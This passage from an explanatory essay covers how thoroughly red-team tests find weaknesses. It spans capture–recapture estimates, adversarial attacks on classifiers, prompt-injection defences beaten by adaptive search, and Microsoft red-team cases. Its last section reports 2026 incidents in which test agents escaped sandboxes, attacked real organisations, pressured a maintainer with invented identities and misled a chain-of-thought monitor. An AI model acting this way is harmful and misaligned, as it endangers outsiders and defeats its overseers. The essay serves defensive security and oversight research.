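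Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how badly dependence between logs can distort an estimate of how many AI agent actions are missing from them. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions, so the true number of actions was known, and repeatedly stopped and restarted the software that carried log records. Two similar logs lost records in the same outages, and the 95% interval based on them contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. With a different kind of record, the final state of the system, the interval contained the true number in 269 of them. Theodoro excluded 23 other runs because of technical faults.

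In a simulation, Theodoro also made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before, so nothing in the output would have warned the user. The experiment was about lost records, not attacks, but its lesson also applies to choosing a second red team. Its members should be likely to miss things for different reasons than the first team's.

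### How the estimates perform in practice

Böhme tested the formulas on six programs, fuzzing each one ten times. For four of them, the estimated total number of routes came within 10% of the final figure in the first 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. But the final figure was itself an estimate, made after 100 hours, so the experiment is better evidence that the estimates settled than that they were right. One run seemed to level off at about 2,000 routes, then suddenly rose to 2,500 after some 65 hours. A red team could see a similar jump if somebody discovers late in the test that a cleaner's badge opens the stockroom.

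Since at least 1992, software engineers have applied capture–recapture to software inspections, in which reviewers look for faults in designs or code. Each reviewer corresponds to a team. Theodoro notes that the method also fails in inspections when reviewers are not independent.

Recent work on AI uses these methods. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good–Turing to estimate how often a machine-learning system will meet conditions that its tests hardly covered. In a 2026 preprint that Theodoro cites, Daishiro Hirashima estimates how complete an AI model's security audit is by treating each angle of review as a separate team. In another 2026 project, Parit Kansal used AI judges to count labelling errors. The intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a simple count.

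*The History Is the Detector* (2026) gives the clearest warning. Its scanner searches code for places that match known kinds of flaw, then asks an AI model whether each place is really vulnerable. Ten identical scans of an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library, reported 243 distinct places. Of these, 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. A version of Chao's formula for repeated scans estimated that there were about 302 such places in total, so the ten scans seemed to have found about 80% of them.

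But developers had since disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version, and the scans had reported only four. The scanner never listed 14 of the 21 as candidates, in most cases because it had no rule for that kind of flaw, and it filtered out two more before the model saw them. More scans wouldn't have reported any of these 16. The paper describes the figure of 302 as an estimate of what this scanner could report, and the figure included unconfirmed findings. A red team that never considers the guard has the same problem, however often it repeats the test.

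Developers who keep checking an estimate and stop as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of a run of lucky results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure, and this limit stays valid however often developers check it. The researchers tested the method on real sessions with AI coding agents, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. It needed an average of 3,045 labelled sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%.

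Even that guarantee applies only to ordinary users, whose requests keep arriving in roughly the same proportions. The method can correct for a change in the mix of tasks if the testers know what the change is. If the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one session to the next, Li and colleagues write, the problem would be "hopeless", because testers could not use past sessions to predict future ones. An attacker who has studied the site is close to that case, since he chooses the night and the route. The method also treats all failures alike, so a very rare but catastrophic one can easily stay below the limit.

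### Should owners reject a clean result?

Johnston argues that undiscovered vulnerabilities always exist, so an assessment that finds none is useless, and the owner must reject it and hire different assessors "who will do the job correctly". The first maxim in his *Physical Security Maxims* (2008) is that any device, system or programme has an unlimited number of vulnerabilities, most of which nobody will ever discover. He describes the maxims as tongue-in-cheek, but essentially correct 80–90% of the time.

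His experience supports the rule. His team defeated all 244 kinds of seal it studied in detail, so a report that a seal has no weaknesses more likely reflects a poor assessment than a perfect seal. Assessors may also have a conflict of interest, and they can never be sure they have found the best attack.

A little probability shows what the rule depends on. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 90% chance that the warehouse has a serious weakness, and that the team would find one half the time if it existed. After a clean result, the chance of a weakness is

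0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 82%,

so the owner has learned very little. If the team would find a weakness 95% of the time, the chance drops to 31%, and the result is worth having. Johnston starts from a 100% chance. No clean result can lower that, whoever the testers are, so all it can tell him about is the testers.

But an owner can't follow the rule literally for every test. If a test checks whether a guard reaches the loading door within four minutes of an alarm, and he does so in 60 trials out of 60, it would make no sense to keep hiring new testers until one sees him arrive late. The same is true when the test checks a repair. If a tester can no longer smuggle stock out through the rubbish cage because someone has started inspecting it, that is the result the owner wanted.

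The rule would also distort broad assessments. If owners repeat every clean assessment until somebody finds a vulnerability, every accepted report will contain one, however secure the site is. Testers who know this will be tempted to add a trivial finding to get paid.

Johnston could reply that narrow tests aren't vulnerability assessments. He thinks that assessing one piece of a system is usually a waste of time and breeds overconfidence, and he compares "passing" an assessment to passing an IQ test. SecurityInfoWatch's trade magazine article *Debunking vulnerability assessment myths* likewise says that the purpose of an assessment isn't to certify a product as good or ready for use. Much of the disagreement disappears if owners accept a clean result from a narrow test but don't treat it as a verdict on the whole site. When a broad search finds nothing, Johnston is right that an owner should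 suspect the testers first, and the owner can check them.

### Planting weaknesses

In a seeded test, somebody plants known weaknesses and counts how many the team finds. At the warehouse, the owner might leave a former worker's badge active, unplug a camera, tape the alarm code inside a cupboard, and have a supervisor stop checking one kind of delivery. The testers shouldn't know how many weaknesses were planted, because they may stop looking once they have found that many.

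Suppose the owner plants ten weaknesses, and the team finds seven of them along with 14 real ones. If the real weaknesses were about as hard to find as the planted ones, the team found about 70% of them too. That puts the total number of real weaknesses at about 14 / 0.7 = 20, with six still unfound. This is capture–recapture again, with the planted weaknesses in place of the marked fish.

The calculation is also useful if the team finds no real weaknesses. A team that finds 70% of weaknesses would miss one 30% of the time, both of two 9% of the time, and all of three 2.7% of the time. The owner can reasonably rule out three or more weaknesses of that difficulty, but not one or two. Ten is a small sample, however. A team that finds seven of ten might find anywhere from 35% to 93% in the long run, and even a team that finds all ten could be missing up to 26%, by the same formula as for ten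 failed attacks.

The number of planted weaknesses can affect what share of them a team finds. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one of the AI models found 91% of the flaws in C programs when each file contained one, but 39% when each contained nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, reports the same pattern in a benchmark of 20,000 files. People may behave differently, but planting many more weaknesses than a site normally has could cause a test to underrate a good team.

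The bigger problem is that an owner can plant only the weaknesses he has thought of. If wearing out the guard has never occurred to him, the test can't measure whether the team would think of it. Real weaknesses discovered later make a better test. In a second experiment, *The History Is the Detector* used an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, with 64 vulnerabilities that its developers had since disclosed. The best of five AI set-ups found 33. All five together found 43 and missed 21, including four in files that none of the tools could read.

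The warehouse owner can do something similar by temporarily undoing old repairs, or by borrowing methods from thefts at other companies that the testers haven't heard about. He should include weaknesses in people's routines as well as in equipment, and record the two separately, since a team may be good at finding one kind but not the other. Somebody also has to watch the planted weaknesses during the test and remove them all afterwards, because a real thief could use them.

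### Writing up a clean result

"The testers found no vulnerabilities" is accurate but invites the reader to conclude that there are none. An honest version for the warehouse, with invented details, might read:

> From 3 March to 14 April, four outside testers tried to take a marked box from the stockroom. They tried each of the six methods listed below ten times, at times the guards did not know. Staff stopped all 60 attempts. If the attempts were independent and conditions stay the same, the best of these methods could still work up to 26% of the time (95% upper limit). The testers found seven of the ten weaknesses that the owner had planted. The result does not apply to bribery, force or entry through the neighbouring building, which the testers did not try, or to methods that nobody thought of.

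Which methods a red team tried matters as much as how many attempts it made. *AutoPI* (2026) makes this argument for attacks that hide instructions in the text an AI agent reads. One working technique is enough to break the agent, and automated attackers tend to settle on a few techniques, so testers should report which ones they covered alongside the success rate.

The write-up should also say how much effort went into the test, which can be hard to measure when the testers work on their own. For a large public test of an AI model's safeguards, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured effort by dividing time into fixed intervals and counting a person as active in any interval with at least one query. The researchers chose the interval length to fit the hours some participants reported in a survey, and they warn that people may have overstated those hours.

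Johnston wants any company that says its product has been assessed to show a summary of the assessment to whoever hears the claim. The summary would omit sensitive details but give the assessors' identity, the cost and effort, and the number of successful attacks. A buyer could then see, for example, that a test with no successful attacks is weak evidence of security if two of the manufacturer's own engineers spent only an afternoon on it.

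## How defences built on machine learning have been tested

Researchers who build defences from machine learning often report few or no failures. Many also publish their software, so others can later attack the same defence and check the result. For years, the usual test was a mathematically sophisticated attack, although people who evade these defences for money seem to prefer much cruder methods.

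### Why a tiny change can fool a classifier

A learned classifier turns its input into numbers, combines them into a score and compares the score with a threshold. During training, a program adjusts the weights in that combination until the scores mostly agree with the labels on thousands of examples, so nobody has to write a rule for what a burglar looks like, for example.

Imagine that a warehouse camera has such a classifier and raises an alarm when a picture scores above 0. The simplest kind multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

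s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Anyone who knows the weights knows how to lower the score. He darkens the pixels with positive weights and lightens the ones with negative weights. If he changes each pixel by ε, the score falls by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If each of 10,000 pixels has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each changes by 1% of the brightness range in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A picture of a burglar that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the alarm doesn't sound. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about 0.01.

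Modern classifiers have many layers, so an attacker can't read the effect of each pixel directly from the weights. He computes it instead. The gradient is a list of how fast the output changes as each input number changes, and a gradient-based attack uses it to find the most effective small change. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, give the formula for one of the most widely used versions:

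x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Here x is the original input, J measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each change. More effective versions take many small steps. All versions require access to the model's internals, or to a copy similar enough to develop the attack on.

Researchers had good reasons to favour automated attacks. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made the surprising discovery that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how programs that needed little computing power broke image defences far more reliably than any person could. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. A program is also easy to rerun on the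 next defence. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design, so that a defence doesn't depend on keeping it secret.

A burglar, however, would have to alter the picture between the camera and the classifier. If he could do that, he could just as well replace it with a picture of an empty aisle.

### A hundred phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for gradient-based attacks outside the laboratory. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of one. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which checks for web pages that imitate a known brand to steal passwords.

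A detector of this kind compares a screenshot of each page with the real pages of the brands it covers. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one company uses the result. If the detector is highly confident that a page imitates a brand, the company treats the page as phishing. If confidence is low, the company lets the page through as an unrelated site. Anything in between goes into a queue for a human analyst.

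In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest more closely, and the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. The phishers who made these pages used simple methods such as cropping, masking parts of the picture and stretching the logo. The researchers note in their slides that such techniques are decades old.

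Researchers can only infer what the makers of evasive pages intended. A stretched logo might be a deliberate trick or just careless work, and Draganovic and colleagues call most of the evasive pages they received "poorly crafted".

How the pages were selected matters more, because the 100 pages come from the queue of uncertain cases and so leave out any page that the detector confidently passed. A well-made gradient-based attack could make the detector confidently pass a page, and no analyst would then see it. The study therefore shows that crude changes can get a page past automatic blocking, but it can't rule out that attackers also use sophisticated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

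"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" also examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team the first, so the number of queries was a poor guide to how long people had worked. The paper also found that, of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

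A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) showed volunteers pages with different evasive changes and analysed the reasons they gave for their verdicts. Only 11% of the responses about pages with typing errors came from people who thought the page was genuine, compared with 49% for pages with a new background. Typing errors were good at evading the detector, so a test of the detector alone would have overrated them. The volunteers knew they were looking for phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual.

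Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants that the study was about phishing. Most participants easily recognised some of the evasive pages, but the best-made ones deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts.

### Rules that real attackers needn't follow

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that defence papers mostly studied "toy games" with no specific security problem behind them. In the usual game, the attacker is given an input the classifier handles correctly and may change it only slightly. Few papers explained why a real attacker would accept either condition.

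Gilmer and colleagues list other rules that could apply:

| What the attacker may submit | Where the rule might apply |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so little that nobody could tell | Common in research, seldom with a real case behind it |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Any input that seems normal to a person | An advertisement that secretly gives a voice assistant a command |
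| Any input with the required content or function | Malware, which must still work |
| Anything at all | A command to a voice assistant when nobody is listening |

Their clearest example is someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, and who has to get past software that recognises the original broadcast. He can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. His viewers will notice but won't mind, because they want the stream to stay up. A defence that withstands every invisible change to the picture could still fail against all of these visible ones.

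They ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing case in which those rules apply, though they don't object to imagining future threats. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is part of a larger system.

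The best-known story about breaking the rules comes from the 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology. He describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect people while a group of Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected from a distance, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

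The detector had apparently learned what walking people look like. A guard watching the same scene would have noticed a tree coming towards him, so the trick worked only because the Marines did not have to fool a person. They needed hardly any equipment, though six days in front of the detector may have shown them what it responded to.

Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, and there seems to be no published test report with the detector's normal error rate or the number of attempts. The story illustrates well an attack that the training data didn't cover, but it is no basis for estimating how often a cardboard box would work against another detector.

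### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from this work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, including that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". They found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give.

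In one of their cases, a model that accepts both pictures and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the instructions appeared as writing on a picture. Anyone with basic image-editing software could make such a picture.

In another, more elaborate operation, the testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data and used them to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The attack involved no gradients, and the testers wrote all the prompts by hand, but it was not simple, because chaining the steps took skill and an understanding of the whole system.

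Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm an attacker could cause and working backwards to the ways of causing it. They also advise testers to consider what the model can do. A small model that can't read an encoded message can't follow instructions hidden in one, so testing it for that attack would probably waste time. A larger model may understand the message, which would make it easier to attack.

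These lessons are useful, but they come from a company's account of its own work. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often each technique succeeded or how often the team tried gradient-based attacks. Their evidence supports trying simple attacks first more than it supports any estimate of how much better they work.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

Defences for language models mostly address two problems. In a jailbreak, the user persuades a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email. An AI agent that follows those instructions might send private files to a stranger.

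Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences against these attacks. Some add instructions that remind the model of its task. Others train the model on examples of attacks, put a separate detector in front of it, or rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. In the tests originally reported for most of these defences, attacks almost never succeeded. The testers had generally used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence.

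Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work. For most of the prompt-injection defences, this was an automated search:

1. A language model writes several versions of the hidden text.
2. The program tries them on the defended agent and records what it does.
3. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10.
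4. The first model sees a selection of earlier attempts with their grades, and writes new versions.

The search used at most 800 queries. The researchers ran it on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The table compares it with a single fixed attack template that comes with AgentDojo. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the attack worked.

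| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
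| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show how misleading a fixed attack can be. The template failed in all 80 attempts on this model, so a tester who used only the template would have given a perfect score to every defence and to the undefended model. Those failures put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 3.7%, but that limit applies only to the template. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model.

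An attack program that learned from its own results did at least as well against the remaining defences. It defeated Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks, in 100% of cases, and RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction, in 98%. The researchers used a gradient-based attack only on RPO, where it succeeded in 96% of cases. They consider such attacks on language models unreliable because text changes in whole words or fragments and can't shift slightly as a pixel can.

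Data Sentinel comes closest here to a case where a sophisticated test missed a simpler attack. It instructs a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text being checked. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text probably contains an injection. Its developers had tested it with a gradient-based attack, among others, and reported that the detector missed almost nothing. But the learning program got past it in every case, using ordinary sentences that redefined the agent's task without appearing to change it.

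### Cheap attacks and attacks that only people found

Anyone who had those sentences could have pasted them into a document, but discovering them took far more work. For each case, the learning program ran 32 separate sessions of five attempts and then adjusted its own weights. Its first attempts against Data Sentinel were poor, and it improved only after it found a few examples that partly worked.

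Successful searches typically took far fewer queries than the standard gradient-based attack on language models, which uses 256,000 (500 steps of 512) to produce a suffix of 20 word fragments. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median for successful searches was 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. Against GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 without a defence and between 38 and 110 with one.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, but didn't know which defences it had. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length, and the shortest one in each challenge won $200. This scoring rewarded short entries, but they didn't necessarily take little effort, since someone might spend an evening trimming a text that already worked.

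The researchers could compare the contestants with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 of them (69%).

As a group, the contestants did better than the automated search, but this doesn't show that a person is a better tester than a program. The search ran once on each scenario, while up to several hundred people tried it, and a group that large can succeed even if each member has little chance. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. It would be fairer to compare the group with several independent runs of the search, which Nasr and colleagues expect would raise its score.

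The paper says that contestants beat every challenge, but it also lists a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 in one travel task, both with and without a detector. This may be due to rounding, since a single success among more than 2,000 entries would appear as 0.0%. The contest was also stricter than the automated tests, because the agent had to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's.

The nine attacks that only people found may still be simple, since the finished text takes almost no effort to send. But the paper doesn't report how long people worked on them or whether the same text would work on a different task, so readers can't tell whether one amateur could have found them in an afternoon.

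Programs that test defences have weaknesses of their own. While attacking one defence, the learning program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. A program that does well on exercises may also do much worse on real systems. In early 2025, the agent that Carlini and colleagues built broke 75% of image defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in their original, messy code. Models have improved greatly since then, so results should be better now, but an owner should still try an automated tester on real systems before relying on it.

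### Defences that withstood crude attacks

PIGuard and MELON both cut the fixed template's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. They failed only against a search that could adjust its text after each attempt. MELON also made the contestants' work much harder in one task with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it cut their success rate from 11.1% to 0.4%, or from about one in nine entries to one in 250. But with one version of GPT-5, entries succeeded slightly more often when MELON was on.

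Some attackers get only a few attempts, far fewer than 250. The automated search also received detailed feedback, including the detector's confidence score where there was one. Someone who sends a single email to a stranger's AI agent gets no such feedback, unless he can buy the same product and practise on it. Knowledge of the defence also helps the attacker. On another model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how it worked and 95% of the time once the researchers supplied a full description.

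Real systems can withhold feedback deliberately. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers, the first of which block attacks that depend on many attempts. The verdict also comes after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made the difference. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) similarly argues that outsiders can't learn from software that watches a company's network for intruders, because they can't see its output. In the paper's experiments, regular retraining on recent data also made gradient-based attacks less effective, even when that data contained no such attacks.

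Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter what users ask a model and what it answers, are probably the best example of a defence that people defeated only with a lot of work. In the first test, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. That version also refused too many harmless requests. When Anthropic put a revised version online in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The participants presumably tried crude attacks early on.

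Some defences remove a route of attack. In a "plan-then-execute" design, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text can't add a new action. This also means the agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios.

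Detectors also interfere with legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI. A company that installs such a detector may soon switch it off, as the gallery guards did with their alarm.

### When worst-case attacks are worth the money

A defence that stops a crude attack may still fail against a better one, so testers use worst-case optimisation to look for the strongest attack that a set of rules allows. If that attack fails, every weaker attack within the same rules must fail too, although in practice testers can only approximate the strongest one. Attacks outside the rules remain untested. For example, a guarantee about 1% changes in brightness doesn't cover a man in a cardboard box, which is why choosing the wrong rules does so much harm.

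Worst-case attacks are also useful for comparing designs. elShehaby and Matrawy used them on about 2,200 versions of a network intrusion detector. They admit that real attackers would rarely have the access this requires. But they found that detectors with fewer layers were harder to fool, and that a small, simple one held up better than larger ones trained specifically to resist attack. Testing with a few known tricks might not have revealed this pattern.

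Training a classifier to resist worst-case attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when this is worthwhile. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, and that the robust one handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all errors cost the same, robustness pays only when

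z < A × p.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust classifier can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This calculation does not include the extra computing needed to train it, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much.

A missed attack usually costs more than an ordinary mistake, however. If it costs k times as much, the same reasoning gives

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp).

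When a missed attack is 100 times as costly, the acceptable loss rises to about 48 points, and robustness looks like a bargain.

But p should include only the attacks that robust training would stop. If 99 attackers in 100 crop the picture or stretch the logo, and the training covers only invisible changes, p falls from 1% to 0.01%. The acceptable loss drops to 0.94 points, even if a missed attack still counts 100 times as much. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models and suggest changing the system around the classifier instead.

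Publishing habits may make this harder to judge. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counts 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers in the bibliographies of 16 surveys, and argues that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions. One success is enough for an attack paper, but a defence has to withstand every attack tried later. A company would learn more about p from its own failed and successful attacks than from either kind of paper, provided someone also checks a random sample of what the detector let through.

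## Whether tests of monitors for AI agents miss simple strategies too

An AI agent can do harm even without a prompt injection, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut to finish its task. Developers therefore treat the agent itself as a possible adversary and test whether their monitors would catch it.

### An agent and its reviewers

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its software. The agent writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, then uses a tool, such as one that runs commands, and reads the result. It can repeat these steps for hours. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that serves the same purpose as the warehouse walls. A transcript records its reasoning, its actions and the results.

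The monitor has the same parts as the one at the warehouse. A classifier can check each action before it runs, and another language model can read the transcripts afterwards. If either raises a flag, somebody has to work out whether it matters and, if it does, stop the agent.

A red team can instruct a model to misbehave and see whether the monitor notices. It can also leave a harmful shortcut open, without telling the model to take it, and watch what the model does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained in 2025 that watching is harder because a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) has to establish what the model will do when it gets the chance, while a test of ability has to establish what it can do. AISI called alignment tests "still nascent".

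Unlike at the warehouse, the same model can be the agent, the tester and the reviewer, as if one person were the possible thief, the red team and the guard.

### The argument for a shared fault

Someone who suspects that these tests miss simple strategies can argue from four premises:

1. The tests cover the detector and leave out assessment, response and whatever lies outside the sandbox.
2. A small research community writes the attacks, so the ideas overlap.
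3. The tasks are a fixed set, so somebody must have thought of a situation before a test can include it.
4. A clean result covers only what somebody tried, and readers take it to cover more.

If all four premises are true, an agent could pass every test and still have a simple strategy available to it. The premises don't prove that such strategies exist or that agents find them. Several incidents in 2026 are relevant to both points.

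### What went wrong in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had given seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, across 122 runs. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise.

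Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only by invitation, took 17 of the 19 such actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

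The agent's campaign was elaborate, but it got out of the exercise simply by using the internet access that AISI had switched on. AISI had allowed access because real attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It did not anticipate that agents would use the connection against real people, or how far they would go. But a week before the alarm, AISI had published a finding of cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, so it already knew that agents took routes nobody had intended.

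Anthropic similarly found four incidents, covering seven runs, in exercises that one outside partner had built. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The gap here was also simple. Anthropic already knew of milder forms of the behaviour, having described biased reasoning and recklessness in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. But it had neither foreseen nor tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic also largely did not monitor tests run by outside partners. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company's security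 work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

OpenAI's incident was different. In a complex attack during an evaluation, its models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The general danger, however, seems to have been known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble, and The Stack quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned after tests in which models escaped their environments. The claim about a warning is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than what the companies admit themselves.

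EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI has since begun to monitor every internal use of its models that involves tools. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

AISI ran the tests and Anthropic built the model, so each had a stake in how these events looked. Both have arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the transcripts.

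### Whether the tests covered the whole chain

After the incidents, Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the Hugging Face intrusion.

These results are reassuring about the detectors, but the companies already knew these transcripts were bad. During the original runs, the classifiers were off because testers wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. A hypothetical random sample of 10% would have had a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of missing all seven runs.

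Once the alarm went off, AISI staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. OpenAI's 35 seconds likewise start at the order to halt, so they don't include the time someone needs to notice a problem and decide that it is serious.

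Assessment also failed in one of Anthropic's retrospective tests. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. The officers at Y-12 made much the same mistake when they took hammering for maintenance. The Mythos 5 case is the clearest public example of a monitor for AI agents failing for a simple reason. A test revealed the failure, but only after the incident had supplied the transcript.

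### Who writes the attacks

The premise about a small community is hard to check. Alexandra Souly, Robert Kirk, Abby D'Cruz and Xander Davies all co-wrote three AISI studies of model behaviour from 2026. But teams usually write more than one paper together, so this overlap is weak evidence about the field.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI used its own version of Petri, a program released by Anthropic researchers in which one model simulates the outside world while another works on a task. Anthropic's Opus 5 simulated the outside world and classified the results, and it was also one of the models under test. If Opus 5 has a blind spot, it could affect the situations, the scoring and the behaviour at once.

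None of this shows how many people across the industry write attacks on monitors, or how much their ideas overlap. There is too little public evidence to accept or reject the premise.

### Fixed tasks and clean results

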